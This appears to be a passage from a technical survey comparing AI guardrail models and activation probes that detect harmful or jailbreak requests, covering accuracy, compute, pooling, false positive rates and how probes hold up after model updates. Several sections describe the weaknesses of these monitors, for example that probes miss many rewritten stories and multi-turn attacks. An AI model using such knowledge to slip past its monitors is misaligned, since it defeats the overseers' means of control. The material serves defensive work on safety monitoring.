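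| 8B model | Written reasoning | Hidden reasoning | Speed-up | F1, written → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard | 4,408 ms | 342 ms | 12.9 | 83.77 → 83.78 |
| RealGuard, batches of 8 | 792 ms | 57 ms | 13.9 | 83.95 → 84.91 |
| LR-Guard, one at a time | 9,821 ms | 505 ms | 19.4 | 89.10 → 88.87 |
| LR-Guard, batches of 50 | 664 ms | 61 ms | 10.9 | same models |

The F1 scores come from different tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. The times also depend on the set-up. *RealGuard* timed CoLaGuard at 59 ms in its own test, almost the same as RealGuard's time. LR-Guard takes 505 ms for a single request, mainly because it also lists the harmful phrases in the prompt. It produces the verdict alone in 70 ms.

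On requests alone, RealGuard's F1 is 82.82, compared with 80.98 for GuardReasoner. But hidden reasoning can be less reliable against attacks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, GuardReasoner 8B scored 96.6, RealGuard 95.7 and CoLaGuard 88.5. The equal averages on standard tests don't reflect this 8-point loss. CoLaGuard takes more hidden steps than RealGuard, so too few steps cannot explain the loss. LR-Guard scored slightly higher than its teacher on jailbreaks from the same collection, so hidden reasoning need not cause such a loss.

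### Reasoning or better training?

GuardReasoner beats older models such as Llama Guard 3 by a wide margin, but it was also trained on different data. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of the data, Na trained the same 1B Llama model on GuardReasoner's data with the reasoning and with only the labels. Average F1 over three training runs was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The released GuardReasoner 1B, which had additional training, scored 82.05. The 395-million-parameter encoder, which cannot generate reasoning, reached 82.90 on the same data.

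Na concludes that reasoning does not measurably improve accuracy at either 1B or 3B. The evidence for 3B is weaker because Na compared the released GuardReasoner 3B only with the encoder and did not train a 3B model without reasoning.

The *RealGuard* experiments are more favourable to hidden reasoning. RealGuard scored higher than GuardReasoner models trained to give labels directly, by 1.2 points at 1B, 1.4 at 3B and 2.1 at 8B. At 1B and 3B, most of the gain was in recognising refusals, which matters less for blocking harm. At 8B, the F1 on requests also rose by 2 points. Better training data could still achieve as much, since Qwen3Guard 8B, which does not reason, averages 84.5 in loose mode, compared with 84.9 for RealGuard and 84.0 for GuardReasoner.

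When Sai and colleagues removed all six hidden reasoning steps from the trained CoLaGuard, its F1 fell from 83.8 to 80.9, still 5.4 points above Llama Guard 3. Training therefore accounts for most of CoLaGuard's lead. The 2.9-point drop may overstate the value of the steps, because the model had learned to rely on them. A model trained to answer directly might have scored higher than 80.9.

Models that can switch their reasoning on and off allow the most practical comparison. The table gives F1 in percent.

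| Guardrail model | Standard tests, off | Standard tests, on | Custom policies, off | Custom policies, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, two separate models | 83.2 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama 8B, one model with a switch | 84.7 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B, with a switch | 84.8 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 86.8 |

The Llama results come from Sreedhar and colleagues, and the others come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*. On standard tests, the Llama model whose reasoning can be turned on or off performs equally well in both modes. With reasoning off, it scores 1.5 points higher than the model trained without any reasoning. Half of its training examples contained reasoning, which apparently improved its classifications even when it generated no reasoning. An operator with a standard policy can therefore train a model on reasoning examples and keep reasoning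 off in use.

### Policies supplied at run time

Some guardrail models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy as input with every request, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model. *RSafe* describes another such model, trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step about the policy it receives.

Reasoning helps most when the policy contradicts what the model learned. Sreedhar and colleagues used two collections of custom policies. Reasoning raised F1 by only half a point on DynaGuardrail, which includes bans on financial or tax advice and overlaps with ordinary safety rules. It raised F1 from 81.8 to 88.2 on CoSA, which includes settings where normal rules don't apply, such as a game that allows slurs. One-sentence reasoning, which worked on standard tests, reached only 83.7 on CoSA, losing most of the benefit.

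Adding training dialogues in which a chatbot must stay on permitted topics also raised a reasoning model's F1 on CoSA from 86.2 to 90.9.

Newer results are less clear. In NVIDIA's per-policy scores for its 2026 model, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, reasoning raised F1 from 72 to 83 for game development but lowered it from 86 to 73 for film production. The average hardly changed across the five CoSA policies and fell slightly across the four DynaGuardrail categories. Operators should test both modes on their own policy before they commit extra resources to reasoning.

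The model also needs time to process the policy, though far less than it needs to generate its reasoning. On an A100, an 8B model can process about 153 input tokens in the time it takes to generate one output token. A 2,000-token policy therefore adds about 100 ms, roughly the time it takes to generate 13 tokens.

A server can avoid most of this by caching the policy, as Uber's does. The policy must then come before the user's message, because cached values depend on all the text before them. NVIDIA's recommended prompt for Nemotron Reasoning 4B starts with roughly 250 tokens of instructions and harm categories, which the server can reuse. The user's text and the reply come next, followed by roughly 90 tokens on the answer format, which the model has to process again for every check.

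Caching takes a lot of memory when a service has many policies. In an 8B model that shares keys and values within each layer, the cache for a 2,000-token policy takes up about 0.25 GB. A platform with 100 customers, each with its own policy of that length, would need about 25 GB to cache them all, more than the 16 GB for the model's weights. It could cache only the most-used policies and accept the extra 100 ms for the rest.

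### Reasoning and low false positive rates

Written reasoning can lower a guardrail model's recall when few false positives are allowed, a serious drawback that F1 at the default threshold does not show. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on GuardReasoner's data. At the default threshold, reasoning improved accuracy, and the model caught 77% of harmful items but wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones. When the team raised the threshold until at most 1% of harmless items were flagged, recall dropped to 13.8% with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

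The cause is overconfidence. Once the model has written an argument for a verdict, it gives that verdict a probability close to 100%, even when the verdict is wrong. In one example, the probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. A threshold cannot separate such mistakes from correct flags, because both have nearly the same score. Without reasoning, wrong verdicts more often get intermediate scores, and a higher threshold removes them.

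Na found a similar gap, with recall of 10.1% for a reasoning model and 44.8% for the encoder at the same false positive rate. The two models differ in design, so this result is weaker evidence about reasoning itself. Chegini and colleagues could recover the strengths of both modes by combining their scores, but an operator who does this still has to run the reasoning. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked even worse, and on several test sets the model caught nothing at a false positive rate of 1%.

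Many live services need a rate of 0.1% or lower, where the loss could be even larger. The comparisons of CoLaGuard, RealGuard and LR-Guard with versions that write out their reasoning use default verdicts, so it is unknown whether hidden reasoning causes the same overconfidence.

### Explanations written afterwards

Reviewers cannot read a model's reasoning when it takes place in hidden states. Sai and colleagues warn that this can make biases from the training data harder to detect. An operator who needs explanations only occasionally can generate them after the verdict. ThinkGuard, an 8B model, gives its verdict in 38 ms and can then write an explanation in another 1.5 seconds. RealGuard uses a separate 1B model to write explanations from the conversation and the hidden states, which takes 245 ms. LR-Guard can reconstruct its teacher's three texts, and a single check then takes 2.8 seconds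 in total.

These texts are weak evidence of why the model made its decision. LR-Guard's reconstruction is trained to imitate what the teacher would have written, and it can use the prompt as well as the hidden states. One person checked 100 examples and found that the reconstruction preserved the meaning of all three texts in 72 of them. In 15 of the 100, the reconstructed comparison did not support LR-Guard's own verdict.

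In another LR-Guard experiment, replacing the hidden states at the 32 special positions with those from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered the model's confidence in the right answer. The hidden states therefore influence the verdict, but this result does not show that they contain the arguments in the reconstructed text.

A language model judged 87.7% of the explanations for the 8B version of RealGuard acceptable. The figure was still 83.8% when the explaining model was given only the conversation and no hidden states. Most of a good explanation can therefore come from the conversation, without information about how the guardrail model reached its verdict. The explanations can also justify mistakes. In one case, a chatbot wrongly assured a user that a heart drug could not be fatal. RealGuard labelled the reply harmless, and the explanation described it as factual.

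Reasoning written before the verdict is not fully reliable evidence either. Na had a reasoning model write its argument several times and found that the majority verdict differed from the original in only 5% of cases. Na infers that the model decides first and then justifies its decision, but the result would be the same if the reasoning consistently led to one answer. The rising probabilities that Chegini and colleagues observed suggest that writing out the reasoning changes some verdicts, at least among the false alarms they examined.

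A reviewer can test an explanation by removing the phrase it cites as the reason for the verdict and running the check again. If the verdict stays the same, that phrase alone did not determine it. Hidden-reasoning models take about 60 ms per check, so these tests are quick.

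## Probes that read the guarded model's activations

A probe is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of the text. The guarded model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. The best probes are about as accurate as separate text classifiers that need thousands of times more compute. But simple probes fail badly on long prompts, and every probe works with only one version of one model, so using probes takes additional resources that operation counts don't include.

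Several AI companies already use probes. Google runs probes in Gemini that were informed by the work of Kramár and colleagues, and Anthropic screens traffic to some of its models with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer passes a vector of several thousand numbers, called an activation, to the next layer. Each layer also uses information from earlier tokens, so an activation reflects the context as well as the token. For example, the activation at the word "shoot" differs between a question about photography and one about guns.

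A linear probe is a logistic regression, like the simplest classifier in *Reflex-Guard*, but its input is the activation **h** instead of a text embedding:

*z* = **w** · **h** + *b*

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*))

Here *z* is the logit, which can be any number, and *p* is the probability of harm. A logit above 0 means a probability above 50%.

To train a probe, developers run labelled texts through the guarded model, save the activations and adjust **w** and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. The guarded model doesn't change, so the probe cannot affect the quality of the model's answers.

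A probe can use one layer or several. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, and found that probes on fewer layers missed more attacks. Some probes first pass the activation through a small neural network, which can detect combinations of features that a weighted sum misses.

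### Combining the scores of many tokens

A linear probe gives one logit per token, and the operator has to combine these logits into one verdict for the whole text. This step is called pooling, and the choice of method matters a great deal for long texts.

To see why, suppose a probe gives harmless tokens a logit of −4 and harmful ones a logit of 6. The table compares the pooled logits for a short attack (150 harmless tokens and 50 harmful ones), a long attack (10,000 harmless tokens and 50 harmful ones) and a long harmless text in which one token mistakenly gets a 6. The system flags a text if its pooled logit is above 0.

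| Pooling method | Short attack | Long attack | Long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.5 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Attention | 4.7 | −3.1 | −4.0 |
| Highest value of a moving average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Highest single token | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest mean of 10 consecutive tokens | 6.0 | 6.0 | −3.0 |

The mean dilutes the harmful tokens, and the effect grows with the length of the text. Attention pooling reduces the dilution by giving some tokens more weight:

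*z* = Σ exp(**q** · **h**ₜ) × *z*ₜ ÷ Σ exp(**q** · **h**ₜ)

The vector **q** comes from training and determines which tokens count most. In the example, a token with a logit of 6 gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary one. That is enough for the harmful tokens to outweigh the harmless ones in the short text, but 10,000 harmless tokens still outweigh 50 harmful ones.

A moving average gives recent tokens the most weight:

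*a*ₜ = α × *z*ₜ + (1 − α) × *a*ₜ₋₁

With α = 0.5, each token counts half as much as the one after it. The system uses the highest value of the average across the text, so harmless text elsewhere cannot hide an attack. A single stray token can still trigger a false alarm, as with the plain maximum. The last method in the table avoids this because one token has little influence on the mean of ten. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for probes.

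All five methods need little compute as text arrives. In attention, each new token changes the weight of all the others, but Kramár and colleagues point out that the server only has to store the two sums in the formula and add the new token's contribution to each.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

A probe that checks a reply as the model writes it has to score the reply at every token, but the training labels usually apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one leads to a recipe for a nerve agent, ordinary training would label the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The probe would learn to give the opening a 50% probability of harm, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

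Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to the training. First, they averaged the logits over the latest *M* tokens, with *M* = 16:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) ÷ *M*

The averaged logit becomes high only if the probe gives high scores to many tokens in a row. Second, they weighted the error at each token by how harmful the probe considers the text at that point:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × *E*(*y*, *z̄*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(*z̄* ÷ τ)

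Here *y* is the label of the exchange and *E* is the usual classification error, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits. With τ set to 1, as in the paper, a position with an averaged logit of 6 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with −4.

In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, the weight falls on the highest-scoring position, which is the most likely to cause a false alarm. This weighting suits streaming, where a single flag stops the rest of the reply.

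Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. In deployment, the team replaced the 16-token average with a moving average so that the server stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

### How few operations a probe needs

A linear probe on *L* layers with activations of width *d* has *L* × *d* weights and needs two operations for each:

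operations per token ≈ 2 × *L* × *d*

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the compute needed to run a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

Gemma 3 27B is usually described as having 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With these dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token, and the ratio of the 4B classifier's operations to the probe's falls to 12,000. The correction makes no practical difference, because the probe still adds only about 0.001% to the guarded model's 54 billion operations per token, compared with 15% for the classifier.

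A probe on a single layer is even smaller. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which significant harm might follow. They report that the probes matched medium-sized language models at about a millionth of the compute. The formula gives a similar ratio. Activations in that model have 8,192 numbers, so a single-layer linear probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for an 8B monitor. The probes learned from synthetic examples and also worked well on real data from other sources.

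### Anthropic's comparison with text classifiers

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested how large a text classifier a probe can replace. The team trained probes and four separate text classifiers on the same 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The text classifiers belonged to the same model family as the guarded model and needed between 0.6% and 25% of its compute.

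The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways and 2,500 prompts that outside testers had used to get harmful answers. To compare the classifiers, the team measured the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%. This makes the measure far more relevant to a live service than ordinary AUROC.

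| Method | Compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean of all tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About the same as the 25% classifier |

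For the probe in the third row, the system adds a question after the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information. The probe reads only the activation at the end of this question, where the guarded model has combined the information needed to answer it. This takes more compute because the guarded model has to process the extra tokens.

For the last method, the team copied the guarded model's final layer and retrained the copy to classify content as harmful or not. The check shares all the earlier layers with the guarded model, so it reuses most of the computation. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the guarded model's existing representations matter more than the number of layers retrained.

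The compute estimates in the table are rough. Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential, so the team chose three of them only for illustration. The 0.1% for a probe is probably far too high, judging by the estimate for Gemma. The retrained layer and the added question can also delay the first token of a reply because both require extra computation by the guarded model, whereas a small text classifier can run in parallel on other hardware.

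A bigger uncertainty is that nobody attacked these classifiers directly. The outside testers had worked against other Claude models with other safeguards, and had no feedback from the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. A prompt that manipulates the guarded model also changes the activations the probe reads.

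The later probe, which reads all layers and was trained with the new loss, did better. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained it on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons. They set every threshold so that 0.1% of WildChat conversations were refused. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost matching a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beating one about a third of that size. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so the 0.1% rate on general chat understates how often it wrongly flags requests from scientists.

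The test also used recorded attacks, not ones designed to fool the probe. It still shows that the probe's mistakes differ more from the text classifiers' mistakes than the text classifiers' mistakes differ from each other, so a probe works well with a text classifier in a cascade.

### Prompts of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested probes under harder conditions, using them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, including prompts that contain whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, but the team trained most of the probes only on short ones. For comparison, they had three Gemini models judge the prompts.

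The last column of the table gives the overall test error, a weighted average of the error rates on nine test sets. The weights are the same ones the team used to set its thresholds, and false alarms on ordinary traffic get the most weight. All figures are percentages. The rewritten attacks are requests that another model disguised as part of a story.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
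|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Rolling-attention probe, highest token | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 2.50 |
| Rolling-attention probe (selected) | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
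| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |

The errors follow the pattern of the invented example. The mean linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks, and the ordinary attention probe missed 88%. The moving average caught almost all of the long attacks but flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts, which gave it the worst overall error in the table. It did well in Anthropic's study, where the prompts were probably much shorter. A stray peak has 4,500 times as many chances to occur in a prompt of 900,000 tokens as in one of 200.

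MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, first passes each activation through a small network to get a vector **y**ₜ. It then scores the tokens in several different ways, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each:

*z* = Σ over heads *k* of the highest **v**ₖ · **y**ₜ

Each head has its own learned vector **v**ₖ, so one head can respond to malware and another to stolen passwords, for example. Long harmless text cannot dilute the heads' scores, but a stray token can raise them. The probe flagged 8% of the long harmless prompts.

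The rolling-attention probe limits both problems. It computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. Only the other nine tokens in a stretch can dilute a harmful one, and a stray token is averaged with its neighbours. The probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. The team selected it for further experiments.

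In Kramár and colleagues' results table, the probe with the highest-token rule has an error of 2.50%, which is better than Flash Lite but worse than Flash and Pro. The table therefore does not support their claim that this probe outperforms all the language models. The best probes come close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost.

The selected probe and Flash also have different weaknesses, despite their similar averages. The probe missed 2% of known jailbreaks, compared with 9% for Flash, and flagged half as many harmless questions about cybersecurity. But it missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, twice as many as Flash, and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. An attacker who knew this would use one of those last two types of attack.

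### What long-context training costs

Training directly on long prompts also works. The attention probe trained this way had the lowest error of any probe, at 2.38%, but training it took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts.

Memory is the main reason that training probes on long prompts is difficult. If each token's activations at one layer consist of 5,000 16-bit numbers, a million-token prompt takes up 10 GB per layer. The full set of activations did not fit in the memory of the processors that trained the probe, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. A better pooling method achieved nearly the same accuracy without this overhead.

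The 22-fold increase in cost applies to training rather than to each check, but it would make searching for a good probe very expensive because developers train many of them. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions. The best design had an error of 2.53% and picks out the highest-scoring tokens much as MultiMax does.

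A probe's design affected its error far more than its starting point did. With typical starting points, the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean linear probe. Choosing among the 100 starting points usually reduced the error by only about 0.3 percentage points. The differences between the top probes are small enough to be due to chance, so the table doesn't show which is best.

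### Iris Cyber Probe and its memory

Fixed pooling rules apply the same formula to every token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the Iris Cyber Probe, which learns what information to retain. Their company, Reflection AI, built it for its own model Beam, a mixture of experts with 501B parameters, 23B of them active.

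The probe takes the 5,120 activation values at one layer, reduces them to 64 and updates a memory **m** of 128 numbers:

**m**ₜ = (1 − **g**ₜ) × **m**ₜ₋₁ + **g**ₜ × **c**ₜ

Here **c**ₜ is the new content from the current token, and **g**ₜ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old memory **c**ₜ replaces. This is a moving average in which α changes with every token. If a user mentions early on that a server belongs to someone else, the probe can keep this information through pages of harmless code. A final weighted sum turns the memory into a harm score. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and needs 0.7 million operations per token.

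The training data also differ from those of the earlier probes. A language model divided 52,387 long conversations with AI agents into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million chunks separately. With these labels, the probe can learn where the harm is in a conversation, not just whether there is any. In a matched test, chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from about 0.64 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels for whole conversations were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm.

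Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model that received the policy and judged each chunk in a single call. They set the thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% or 1% of the harmless conversations in a validation set.

| | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
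| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, but the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. Most of these false alarms came from conversations that contained harm elsewhere. The probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in such conversations and 0.8% of those in entirely harmless conversations. Some of the flagged chunks looked harmful on inspection, so part of the difference is probably due to wrong labels.

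The probe and the other monitor are nearly equal at the 5% setting when the task is only to detect whether a conversation contains harm. At the 1% setting, which is closer to what a live service needs, the probe caught 15 percentage points more of the harmful conversations. A simpler probe without memory also did well, catching 92.7% of harmful conversations at the 5% setting and 75.7% at the 1% setting, so the memory mainly helps to locate the harm.

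The comparison favours the probe because the same labelling procedure produced the training and test labels. The probe could learn that procedure's conventions from a million examples, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The probe's advantage disappeared on a separate test of short, isolated requests. At the 5% setting, it caught 79% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76% and flagged 2.9%. When few false alarms were allowed, all three language models in the study ranked these requests better than the probe did.

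At the 5% setting, the false alarm rate on everyday work was well below 5%, because the threshold had been set on deliberately difficult validation conversations. Among 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and 0.09% at the 1% setting. Kimi K3, which judged whole sessions here, flagged one session at the 5% setting and none at the 1% setting.

In an earlier test of Beam without the probe, 1,282 of 15,507 attacks succeeded. The team then replayed those 1,282 attacks. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged all but 87 by the end of the reply, which would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The 87 missed attacks covered 16 of the 88 harmful tasks in the test. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so a determined attacker could probably find more attacks that the probe misses.

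### Running a probe inside the serving software

Iris Cyber Probe does about 0.0015% as much arithmetic as Beam, but its measured effect on the service was much larger. Alfano and colleagues built the probe into SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers, and released each token to the user only after its score arrived. They ran Beam on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users.

| | No probe | Probe on one of the four GPUs | Probe on a fifth GPU |
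|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of output | none | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Loss of output per GPU | none | 4.8% | about 20% |
| Median time for a full response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

The 0.6% figure does not include the price of the extra GPU. Five GPUs produce slightly less text than four did before, so output per GPU falls by about a fifth. Sharing one of the existing GPUs is therefore much cheaper, although it raises the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 ms. An extra GPU would make more sense if it could score the traffic of several servers, but the team did not test this.

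Most of the overhead comes from moving data, scheduling the work and waiting for scores. These depend on the serving software, so a developer cannot predict them from the probe's size. A loss of about 5% is much smaller than the 23.7% that Anthropic's first pair of text classifiers added.

Ordinary serving software is built to return text, so engineers have to add a way to pass activations to the probe. When a server reuses cached calculations from earlier in a conversation, it doesn't produce those activations again, so a probe with a memory needs a saved copy of its state from that point. Alfano and colleagues provide integration instructions for SGLang and for vLLM, another widely used program, which should reduce the work for others.

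### Access, labels and storage

A probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that uses a closed model through an API receives only text, so it has to rely on the provider's probe or add a text classifier. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can train a probe, but the probe will not work on a different model. Offering five models therefore requires five probes, whereas one text classifier could check them all.

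A probe also has a fixed policy. A guardrail model that reads a written policy can follow a new rule immediately, while a probe needs retraining on new labelled examples, sometimes a large number of them. Iris Cyber Probe was still improving at a million labelled chunks, each of which had taken several calls to a language model. The examples also have to resemble real use. When the team trained the probe only on artificial conversations, its score on conversations from deployment and outside suppliers fell from 0.84 to 0.70, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

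Storage can limit a probe's design. The training conversations for Iris Cyber Probe contain 2.1 billion tokens. Saving the activations of one layer at 16 bits would take about 22 TB, and each additional layer would take the same amount. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations for single-layer probes because developers can then test new designs without running the large model again. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead recompute the activations during training for probes that read all layers.

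### Probes after a model update

Companies often change a model after training a probe on it. They may quantise it to save memory or fine-tune it for a new task. Either change alters the activations, and the probe may then misclassify them without any visible sign of failure.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal data, and unsafe requests that a model should refuse. Duan then applied 12 kinds of updates to the models and retested the unchanged probes. This produced 2,520 results, one for each combination of model, layer, task, update, and training run.

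| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three groups of methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model with adapters | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation is designed to keep the model's calculations as close to the original as possible, so the activations change very little, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging the adapters into the model's weights, rather than keeping them separate, made no difference.

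Averaged over all updates, 57% of the results for personal data showed a large drop, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for refusals. AUROC understates the loss at strict thresholds. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 points. That recall figure is imprecise because the test sets had at most about 150 harmless items, so one or two of them determine the 1% threshold.

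The information that a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning, but in a slightly different form. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also found a cheaper repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and the new model and fits a matrix *A* that converts the new activations back:

*A* × **h**_new ≈ **h**_old

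The old probe then works on the converted activations. In a targeted test, this conversion repaired all 111 damaged cases, but by a lenient standard. A case counted as repaired if the probe regained half of the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, and a probe at 0.70 would be useless in a live service. Average results were much better than this. For personal data, the repaired probes reached an AUROC of about 0.86, the same as before the update.

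Results from two small models are weak evidence about systems hundreds of times larger, but retesting a probe after each round of fine-tuning takes few resources. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model would have to retest the probe on every customer's version. The matrix repair is meant for updates to the same model, so switching to a newly trained model will generally require a new probe, trained on that model's activations, and a new threshold.

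## Checking long conversations and streamed replies

A probe scores each token once, as the guarded model processes it. A separate guardrail model often rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so the total number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of turns. Caching removes most of this repetition. Operators can also give the guardrail only part of the conversation, but it may then miss harm that a user spreads over several turns. With long replies, operators have to choose between making users wait for a check and showing text before the check is complete.

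### How the cost grows with each turn

Suppose every user message has *U* tokens and every reply has *R*. At turn *k*, a check of the new prompt reads *k* messages and *k* − 1 replies, and a check of the new reply reads *k* of each. Over *n* turns, this adds up to

prompt checks = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 × *U* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *R*

reply checks = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 × (*U* + *R*)

In a 20-turn conversation with messages and replies each 100 tokens long, the guardrail processes 40,000 tokens to check the prompts and 42,000 to check the replies, although the conversation contains only 4,000. With 40 turns, the total rises from 82,000 to 324,000.

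A server that keeps the guardrail's cache between turns only has to process the new tokens. But the cached text has to match the new input from the first token onwards, as *Mirage* (2026) explains. Qwen3Guard uses different instructions for prompts and replies, starting from the first lines, so each type of check needs its own cache.

| Set-up | Conversation tokens read in 20 turns |
|---|---|
| No cache | 82,000 |
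| Separate caches for prompts and replies | 7,900 |
| One shared cache | 4,000 |

Instructions placed after the conversation, such as the 90 tokens in NVIDIA's prompt, would add 3,600 tokens over the 40 checks.

Caching also shortens the wait. At turn 20, an 8B guardrail model on an A100 without a cache needs at least 200 ms to process the whole conversation before it can classify the new prompt, but only about 8 ms with one.

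The drawback is memory. For an 8B model that shares keys and values within each layer, the cache for 4,000 tokens takes about 0.5 GB, so 100 open conversations would need about 50 GB. According to *PATTON* (2026), the serving program vLLM keeps old caches until it needs the space, and then has to recompute whatever it deleted. Caches can also expire while a user is thinking. *TraceLab* (2026) estimates that avoiding such losses would cut the cost of two coding agents by at most 12.8%. The same pauses would affect a guardrail model that follows the same conversations.

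### Reading less of the conversation

The simplest way to save resources is to check only the latest message or exchange. In the 20-turn example, this takes 6,000 tokens without any cache, compared with 4,000 for the full history with a shared cache, so the main benefit is lower memory use.

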